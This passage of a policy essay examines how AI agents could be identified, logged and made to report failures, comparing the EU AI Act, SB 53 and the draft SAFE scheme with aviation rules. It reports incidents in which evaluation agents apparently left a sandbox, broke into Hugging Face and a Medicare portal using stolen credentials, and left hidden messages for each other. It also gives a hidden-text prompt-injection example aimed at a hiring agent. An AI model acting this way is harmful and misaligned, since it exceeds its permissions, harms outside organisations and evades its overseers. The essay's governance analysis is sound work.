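The airline can then store a record that ties the booking to an agent, a person and a permission. South and colleagues prefer to set the limits of that permission with formal rules about which resources an agent may use. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to enforce alone, though a model could translate them into formal rules for the user to approve. In the deleted-table case, if the delegation had covered only the test database and the production server had checked it, the server would have blocked the deletion, regardless of where the agent believed it was working.

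Valid tokens do not prove that an agent is behaving properly, because an agent that has picked up hidden instructions from a web page still has its credentials and permissions. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds that holding a key does not prove who is operating the agent or that its code is unchanged. It proposes combining a cryptographic proof of which program is running with a biometric check on the operator.

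Current practice is far from any of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a consultation in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to tie its actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper had received more than 600 formal responses, but the project to demonstrate solutions was still being planned.

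NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on the responses, describes people routinely giving agents their own login details. The record then attributes the agent's actions to the person. The post also criticises static keys and bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. A proof-of-possession token is safer because using it also requires a private key that is not sent with the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

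NIST's initial project will focus on agents within organisations and will not cover external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to start because an organisation can control its own agents, but in July Hugging Face had to deal with external agents from an unknown source.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloadable model with none. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on an OpenAI conference talk, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, but apparently to ask whether OpenAI was itself affected.

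OpenAI's own investigation linked its agents to the intrusion. On 19 July the company detected suspicious activity on its network, and while investigating, it discovered Hugging Face credentials that the agents had found. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI says in its technical report that it determined that day that its agents' activity was "likely related" to the intrusion. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

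A stolen credential that appeared in both companies' investigations had in effect served as the identifier. Neither company could have made the link from its own records alone. The match also depended on OpenAI investigating its own network and telling Hugging Face what it found. If the operator had been a criminal group, or a company that preferred to keep quiet, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible. Identifying OpenAI also changed the event from a suspected crime to a test that had gone badly wrong. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

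Agent identifiers would probably not have helped Hugging Face make the link sooner. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could pick them up. A request made with such a credential looks like a request from its owner, and an agent using somebody else's login has no reason to attach its own identifier. Internet addresses were also unreliable evidence, because the agents relayed their traffic through an account on another service, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement. Anyone who treated the credentials as proof of identity would have accused innocent people. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues warn of such false accusations and advise investigators not to rely on identifiers alone.

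Unsigned labels can also mislead. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, Hugging Face had to correct its account of the outside parties on 30 July. An outside harness involved in the incident was labelled CyberGym, the name of an existing project, but an unknown third party had deployed it and chosen the label.

Better credentials might have prevented some of the damage even if they did not identify the attacker. If Hugging Face's user tokens had worked only with a private key, the 14 leaked tokens would have been useless on their own. But the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and took credentials from inside its systems. An intruder who controls a server can often use the keys stored on it.

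Identifiers would have been more useful inside OpenAI. Many of its research environments shared a single credential for the package server where the agents left their messages, so staff could not tell the agents apart by their logins. With a separate credential for each run, they could have traced a login directly to a transcript. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, but according to Willison, agents found a way on 8 July to leave messages on the server without logging in.

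At least once, OpenAI staff knew where agent activity came from but underestimated it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

### What share trading did about the same problem

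Securities regulators faced a similar problem after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour. Much of the trading was automated, and the orders had passed through many firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator took almost five months to publish their explanation, partly because exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats.

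In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that follows every order in US shares and listed options from the customer to its execution or cancellation. Each firm and each customer has a code. A customer's code stays the same across brokers, so a regulator can link trades that one customer has spread across several firms. Other identifiers link an order's records as it moves from one firm to the next. Brokers must keep the clocks they use for automated orders within 50 milliseconds of NIST's time standard, and exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds.

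Brokers began reporting in June 2020, a decade after the crash. By 2025 the system cost roughly $250 million a year, and the industry was still disputing who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the costs, partly because the SEC had not updated its economic analysis.

Privacy caused as much trouble. The original plan would have put customers' Social Security numbers in the central database, which critics saw as a tempting target for hackers and an intrusion on people suspected of nothing. The SEC dropped those numbers in 2020, along with account numbers and full dates of birth. In 2025 it also exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most American individuals. Regulators can still follow a customer's code through the database and ask the broker for the name. The broker's role is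 much like that of the intermediary Chan and colleagues propose for agents, and anyone designing a register of agents could avoid years of argument by adopting this arrangement from the start.

The audit trail also does not cover stock index futures, so it would not include the large sale that regulators singled out in their 2010 report. An agent that moves between a code host, a payment company and a cloud provider would cross many more boundaries between record systems.

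The biggest difference is that an investor can reach a US stock exchange only through a registered broker, who must establish who the customer is. But anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent, and most of the internet will accept its requests.

### What if a misbehaving agent carries no identifier?

The agents that most need identifying are the least likely to carry an identifier. Advocates of identifiers reply that services can refuse or limit agents without one. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. It became normal without a central authority enforcing it, after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it. Services could similarly slow requests from unidentified agents, and governments could require banks to demand identifiers for large transactions. Under the proposal in the paper on IDs, unidentified agents could still use services,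 within limits.

The later paper on infrastructure suggests that a service could open a separate channel for agents, with simpler interfaces and higher request limits to attract honest operators. The service could then require identifiers there, and close the channel in an emergency without shutting out human customers. Something like this is emerging in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants and a Google protocol that ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction. Payment is a good place to begin because a merchant who accepts a fraudulent order may lose money.

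The reply works only if the service can tell that it is dealing with an agent. Ordinary programs also connect to online services without identifiers, so a service that refused everything unidentified would break a lot of harmless software. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from machines) as a stopgap, but acknowledge that existing ones are unreliable. An agent with a person's login may also pass as that person.

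Refusing agents that lack identifiers can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who runs a downloadable model at home has no AI company to issue an identifier, and would be locked out without a free and simple way to get one. Once identifiers grant access, people also have a reason to steal or borrow them. Identifiers may also attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The research found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

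For these reasons, services should demand identifiers mainly where an unknown agent could do serious harm by ordinary means, such as moving money or phoning strangers. This requirement affects only agents that request access. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face using other people's credentials and flaws in its software.

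## What does the EU AI Act require to be recorded?

Unlike the log contents and identifiers that researchers have proposed, the logging requirements in the EU AI Act are legally binding. The Act became law in 2024 and requires logging only for high-risk AI systems, which face its strictest rules short of a ban. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

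The duties fall mainly on the provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

### What the articles require

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with the changes of July 2026 marked, gives the three purposes that follow. The log has to capture events relevant for:

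1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a change that its provider did not plan for and that affects its compliance or intended purpose
2. the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, which should show whether anything needs correcting
3. the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The provider has to work out which events those are. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to complying with the Act, links the first purpose to identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and the second to detecting drift, a gradual change in the system's data or performance. Both interpretations are sensible, but the article doesn't require providers to adopt them.

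Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The log must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Under Article 14, a deployer normally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

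This short list is the closest Article 12 comes to aviation's list of parameters. It omits the system's version and how close the match was. Because it covers only inputs that produced a match, it would be little help to an investigator trying to learn why the system had missed someone.

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, "where relevant", how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. These instructions serve much the same purpose as the documents airlines keep for converting recorded values into engineering units.

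Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is far longer than the period an aircraft's recorders hold, and about six times Anthropic's default retention period in 2025.

Under Article 21, a provider must give a national authority access to logs on a reasoned request, but again only to logs the provider controls. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to the official text of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the Office can inspect these providers' premises, copy their records and order them to retain data. A retention order could prevent the kind of loss that happened after Alaska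 1282, but only if the Office learns of the problem before the provider would normally delete the data.

### How this differs from the rules for aircraft

Article 12 states what a log should be useful for, whereas the US rule for flight data recorders specifies each quantity to be recorded. Two providers could therefore both claim to comply with Article 12 while recording quite different things, and an investigator would not know what was in either log before opening it.

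Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically, whereas an aircraft's data recorder must run throughout every flight. Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep the logs the system generates. Article 12 does not directly forbid a deployer from switching logging off. However, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could close this gap by instructing them to leave logging on.

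Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. Investigators often use ordinary records and check them against other evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with the stolen credentials in July. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is developing a tool that signs logs cryptographically, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed and its owner can't show otherwise. But the objection is much stronger if there is only one log and the agent could write to it.

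Other parts of the Act offer some indirect protection. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but this does not cover an agent that edits its own log. The AI Office can also fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information. The threat of a fine should discourage the company from doctoring a log, but it does not help detect changes that the company itself has missed.

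The companies that the Act regulates keep the logs themselves. An airline also carries its own recorder, but it is a sealed unit that investigators read after a serious accident. Under the AI Act, the provider decides which events are relevant, builds the logging software and stores part of the logs, so an authority normally sees what the company has chosen to record.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

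None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to National Law Review, the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Guides written earlier still show the old deadline, including one that Help Net Security published while the EU's institutions were negotiating the delay.

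The amended Article 113 on EUR-Lex sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 unchanged, but it clarified an exemption for older systems that could matter as much as the delay. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies. An AI recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could remain exempt from the logging duty indefinitely if its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private companies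 have no final date.

Aviation also treats older equipment leniently, but Congress set a deadline for existing airliners to be fitted with 25-hour voice recorders. The AI exemption may not last long for many agents, because AI companies often replace their models. Switching an agent to a new model would probably count as a significant design change, although the Omnibus gives no test for this.

The rules for products are less settled. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Articles 12, 13 and 19 are among those it may limit. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. Aircraft already come under separate legislation. When the Commission makes aviation rules for AI safety components,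 it must take the Act's requirements into account, including Article 12. The EU may therefore have two recording rules for one aircraft, a detailed one for the flight and a general one for the AI.

### Unfinished standards

Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply much of the detail missing from the Act. Help Net Security identifies two draft standards that were still unfinished in April 2026. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight, while the international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24970, covers only logging by AI systems. In July the Omnibus still cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

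Standards could specify which events to log, which fields to record for each, and a common format. Auditors would then have specific requirements to check, and investigators could compare logs from different companies. The European draft could also gain a legal effect that an international standard doesn't have by itself. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

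How useful both standards are for agents will depend on whether they cover tool calls, changes to memory and work that one agent delegates to another. A standard designed for systems with a single input and output would suit a credit-scoring model but would miss most of what an agent does.

The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12 and the deployer's duties under Article 26. Its guidance on monitoring after release, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. Monitoring is one of the three purposes the logs must serve, and that date leaves providers three months to adapt their logs before the first deadline.

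### Three agents under the Act

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Help Net Security notes that it does not mention AI agents by name, and this was true when the article appeared. The Omnibus has since added "Agentic AI" to a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the code does not make an agent high-risk. The following three cases show how much depends on purpose:

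| Case | Does Article 12 apply? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that screens job applicants | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Annex III covers recruitment |
| The agent that deleted the customer table | No | Database maintenance is not a listed use |
| An unreleased model in a developer's internal test | No | The Act excludes testing before release |

Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads CVs, looks up candidates online, scores them and rejects the lower half. The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, but the exemption does not apply here because the agent makes the first decision itself. The agent also profiles candidates by scoring them on their work history, and the exemption is unavailable for Annex III systems that profile people.

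The required contents of the log are harder to establish. A candidate might hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the agent to award full marks. A log of names, times and scores would show a surprisingly good result but not the reason for it. A regulator could argue that nobody can identify this risk without the text that the agent read, while the vendor might argue that scores are enough to monitor the agent's operation. The regulator's argument is stronger because the first purpose in Article 12 is to identify risky situations, but the article doesn't explicitly say whether the log must include that text.

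The evidence may also be split among three companies. The employer has the final ranking, the vendor has the harness logs, and the model company may have the prompts and the reasoning. The six-month rule does not bind the model company merely because another firm has built a high-risk system on its model. Article 25 requires the vendor and the model company to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. The vendor would be safer recording its exchanges with the model in its own harness, which already handles all of them.

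The agent that deleted the customer table was a general coding agent doing database maintenance, which no entry in Annex III covers. The classification might change if the agent were a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity supply. The Omnibus makes this less likely for ordinary office software because it excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

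Article 12 does not require logging for the maintenance agent, despite its access to live data. That would remain true even if its account could also delete the recruitment agent's entire database, because it would still be a maintenance tool. This is a serious weakness in the Act, because the danger came from the agent's access rather than its purpose. The company could lawfully have kept no record beyond the word "Done", though it may have good commercial reasons to keep a log.

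Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A developer can therefore test an unreleased model in a sandbox without keeping the log described in Article 12. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it is unclear whether it applies to a test like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and attacked a real company.

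The escape probably would not bring such a test under Article 12. The Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in is not one. Even if a court disagreed, the logging duty would not apply, because a general cybersecurity evaluation is not a high-risk use. For the same reason, the duty would not apply if the developer were testing a model it had already released.

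The exclusion ends when the developer uses the system for its intended purpose, even if the system is never sold. A developer that used an unreleased agent to choose among its own job applicants in the EU would be putting a high-risk system into service. If it used the same agent to write software, Article 12 would normally not apply. The Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, in Articles 55 and 73, do not change this.

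### Should the law list what an agent must log?

There are good reasons to keep Article 12 general. It covers systems as different as credit-scoring models, medical devices and software that sorts emergency calls, and a list of tool calls would be meaningless for many of them. A fixed list of what to record can also become outdated. One written for chatbots in 2024 might well have omitted an agent's memory and the messages it sends to other agents. Aviation's list grew over several decades, and each extension needed a new rule.

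Article 12's general wording can require more than a list of events would. If the Act had such a list, a provider could claim to have complied once it had recorded every item. Under Article 12, the provider has to show that its log serves the three purposes, and more events become relevant to those purposes as an agent gains new tools. An authority willing to argue the point could insist on logs of tool calls without waiting for lawmakers to add them to the Act.

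Privacy is another reason for caution. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when organisations replace names with codes or combine the data. A general rule lets a provider keep less data where the risk is low.

Article 12 depends on providers recognising relevant events in advance. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. If companies' monitors miss that many, their predictions about which events will matter deserve little confidence. Providers also have reasons to record less, because logs cost money to manage and may become evidence against them.

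Pustozerova and colleagues apply the objection to agents, pointing out that Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) specify no log fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. They also doubt that the six-month minimum for keeping logs is always long enough for attacks that build up gradually. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for it, but a provider unaware of such an attack will probably choose the minimum.

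Sidhu and colleagues say the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements is a significant gap in how authorities and companies deal with AI incidents in general. When companies keep different kinds of records, incidents are hard to compare, so a fault that affects several companies' agents may look like a series of unrelated mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues want logs to include changes to an agent's task and permissions as well as its actions. They also want organisations to record their safeguards, changes to the system's design and who approved what. In the deleted-table case, this would include the decision to put purge.py on the list of approved scripts.

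Lawmakers could supplement the Act's three broad logging purposes with a minimum list of records for high-risk agents, much shorter than aviation's. Article 12(3) already sets a short minimum for biometric systems. The list for agents should include the system's version, the inputs it received, its tool calls and their results, changes to its memory, the account it used and any human approval. Providers would still have to record whatever else the three purposes required. The Commission could recommend such a minimum in its guidelines before December 2027, although guidelines do not bind companies as the Act does.

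Even with a better list, the Act would not require a log of the customer table's deletion, because the database agent would still be outside Annex III. To cover that agent, lawmakers would have to extend the logging duty to agents that can change or delete important data, whatever their official purpose.

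## Which failures must be reported, how fast, and with what evidence?

Outsiders can't make use of a company's logs until they learn that there is something to investigate. In US aviation, operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the NTSB, and pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence.

### Aviation's compulsory and confidential channels

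Part 830 of the US transport regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988), requires an aircraft's operator to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after an accident, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Operators must also immediately report certain serious incidents, even if nobody was hurt. These include a fire in flight, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and a runway incursion that forces a crew to act at once to avoid a collision.

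The list is specific, so an airline rarely has to debate whether an event belongs on it. But a specific list also has gaps. In 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up with a taxiway in San Francisco but did not land on it, so the item about taxiway landings would not cover the event.

The first notification needs to contain only the details available, so an operator has no excuse for waiting until it understands what happened. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks.

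The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the recordings and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Before then, people may move wreckage only to free someone, protect the public or prevent further damage, and they should photograph or sketch its original position if they can. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the event. It must preserve recordings only "to the extent possible", and the cockpit audio from Alaska 1282 was lost despite this requirement.

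The confidential channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces it to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. The FAA set up the programme in 1975, but it arranged for NASA to receive the reports because it expected more people to come forward if the regulator never learned their names.

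According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the part of the form that identifies the reporter is a separate strip, which NASA time-stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA then removes other identifying details and passes urgent warnings to the FAA. NASA says the people who handle the reports include retired air traffic controllers, mechanics and pilots, who can recognise a hazard from a short description.

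Pilots often file for the sake of the receipt, because it can spare them a penalty. The FAA will not use the report against the person who filed it, but it can still act on evidence from another source. If it finds a violation that way, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
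- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA keeps names confidential in reports of mistakes and near misses, but it forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

### What the AI rules count as an incident

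Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions and deadlines in the main AI laws. The table compares two of these laws with the aviation channels and a draft reporting scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia's Boitano was explaining SAFE when he called the harness a flight recorder. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models.

| Scheme | What has to happen | Deadline | Recipient |
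|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, Part 830 | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediately, with a written report on an accident within 10 days | NTSB |
| ASRS (voluntary) | Any actual or potential safety problem | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver of penalties | NASA |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Public authorities |
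| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from interference with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority for the 24-hour reports |
| SAFE (draft, voluntary) | Unauthorised access to another organisation's system, a breach of confidential information, continued probing after the operator suspects it is unauthorised, and certain near misses | 4 business days | SAFE, in confidence |

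Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and its definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Article 55 also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to report serious incidents, and the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice gives these providers more detailed commitments. Because the Act uses the term "serious incident" in both articles, a break-in by an agent that does no serious harm may not have to be reported under either.

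California's law covers one kind of event even if nobody is hurt, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have counted only events linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

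The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify under this definition. No injuries have been reported, so the attack would have to qualify as deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' hidden messages were meant to deceive OpenAI and whether they made a catastrophe materially more likely. SAFE would require a report either way, because the agents entered another company's systems without permission. Axios quotes the draft as saying that an agent's belief that its surroundings were simulated "may explain an incident", but the organisation must still report it.

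SAFE has the most useful reporting triggers but is the least binding. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft on 4 August as a request for comments, and participation would be voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance behind the draft.

Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on the ASRS, but SAFE depends mainly on reports from organisations, whereas the ASRS was built around reports from individuals. A pilot can tell NASA about a hazard without asking the airline. If an OpenAI engineer had disagreed with the advice to let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, a scheme that relied on the company to file the report would not have given them a way to report it. SAFE would be more like the ASRS if it also accepted confidential reports from employees.

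### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how these rules would work. In June 2026, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). The agent tried to obtain non-public data from a government institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands, read internal files and wrote at least one file.

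Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. In Australian time, except for the first date:

- **18 June (19 June in Australia).** The agent broke into the portal.
- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
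- **10 September, 2.42 am.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm.** The agency's security staff found the email during their daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September.** They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

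If the same thing had happened to a European agency, Article 73 would probably not have required a report. A general research agent is not a high-risk system, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The event would not easily fit California's definition either, because the agent injured nobody and the published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. SAFE would have covered the event if it had been in operation and OpenAI had joined.

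The deadlines are still worth testing because lawmakers could apply them to a broader definition. The table counts US business days and uses 12 August as the date of discovery, although OpenAI may have known earlier that month.

| Time allowed | Due date, counting from the break-in | Due date, counting from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 business days (SAFE) | 25 June | 18 August |
| 15 days (Article 73 and SB 53) | 3 July | 27 August |

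OpenAI sent its email after all four dates. But if the deadlines were counted from the break-in, both would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Changing the starting point moves the due date by almost eight weeks, far more than the difference between SAFE's deadline and the 15-day one.

### When should the clock start?

Under both Article 73 and SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. This is fair to a company that learns of a problem late through no fault of its own, but it gives companies little reason to search their old transcripts, since the period doesn't start until they find an incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of training incidents that followed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).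 A competitor that skipped such a review could have had an identical breach without missing a deadline.

Failures are much easier to detect in aviation. An airline knows when an aircraft has crashed, and a crew knows when it has landed on a taxiway. An agent's break-in may look like a successful research task until somebody reads the transcript. Outsiders sometimes discover such failures first. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a neglected German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

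One remedy comes from the ASRS, where the FAA's 10-day limit can run from the date when a pilot should have known about a violation. (In NASA's shorter summary, the 10 days run only from the event.) A similar test for AI companies would discourage wilful blindness, but it would also cause disputes about what a reasonable company ought to notice among billions of runs. After the 27 June alert, a regulator would have had a good case that OpenAI should have looked harder at that evaluation. The Medicare transcript would be a harder case if no monitor had flagged it.

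A better rule would still start the notification deadline when a company discovers an incident, but would add a separate duty to search for incidents. Companies that run agents with internet access would have to check their transcripts at fixed intervals for unauthorised access to other people's systems, and a regulator could penalise them for not checking even if it never found an incident. Incident reports could help regulators enforce this duty. The European Commission's draft template has separate fields for the date an incident started and the date the company detected it, although Sidhu and colleagues note that the template does not define its dates precisely. A regulator could question a company whose reports regularly showed a gap of two months between those dates.

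OpenAI took about another month after discovery to notify Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Part 830 would not have allowed this, since it requires an airline to call with whatever it knows. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted much the same rule at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where he apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

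Companies have good reason to delay telling the public about a flaw until the victim has fixed it, because other attackers could use it. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. It includes a "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties, though even then OpenAI aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, also sets no strict timetable for publication.

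None of this justifies a delay in telling the victim. Services Australia apparently did not know about the flaw until it read OpenAI's email. Anyone else who found it during those 12 weeks could have exploited it, perhaps to do harm. SAFE rightly sets different timelines for different audiences. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure. Where appropriate, and subject to security and legal limits, they would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days. They would publish an update on repairs within 90 days.

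The recipient also has to be ready. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, admitted that Services Australia could have better managed the inbox, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. Governments that impose a 24-hour or four-day deadline should also provide a phone line staffed at all hours and require companies to use it.

### What evidence should a company keep?

Public accounts of the Medicare breach conflict on whether the agent accessed credentials. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that it had. An EFE report on the October hearing, published by Infobae, listed credentials among the things the agent had viewed. The reporter may have made a mistake, or OpenAI may have learned more after September. Checking the agent's transcript against the portal's own records should settle the question, if both still exist.

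SAFE's draft would require members to preserve prompts, agent traces (records of the steps an agent took), tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. This list covers much of what Ezell and colleagues wanted companies to retain. As with tokens in an ordinary log, members should store only a fingerprint of each credential and revoke the original.

A duty to preserve evidence that begins only when an incident is reported may come too late, because the company has to find the incident first. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the Medicare evidence would have been gone by 18 July, almost four weeks before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI now says it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, but it can review only runs whose records it has kept. The reporting rules therefore depend on the logging rules, and the Act's logging duties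 would not have covered this agent.

Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. In the invented case, after the customer table disappeared, the company would first want to correct the settings file and remove purge.py from the list of approved scripts, but both changes would destroy evidence of the cause.

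But a company can't always leave everything as it was. It may have to stop an agent that is still attacking someone, and the victim has to fix the vulnerability. Services Australia was already making repairs on 14 September, while its staff were still working out what had happened. Part 830 sensibly resolves the same conflict by letting people move wreckage for safety and having them record how it lay. This is easier with software than with an aircraft, because an engineer can often copy the settings, the memory and the harness version before changing any of them. AI reporting rules should require those copies unless making them would prolong the harm.

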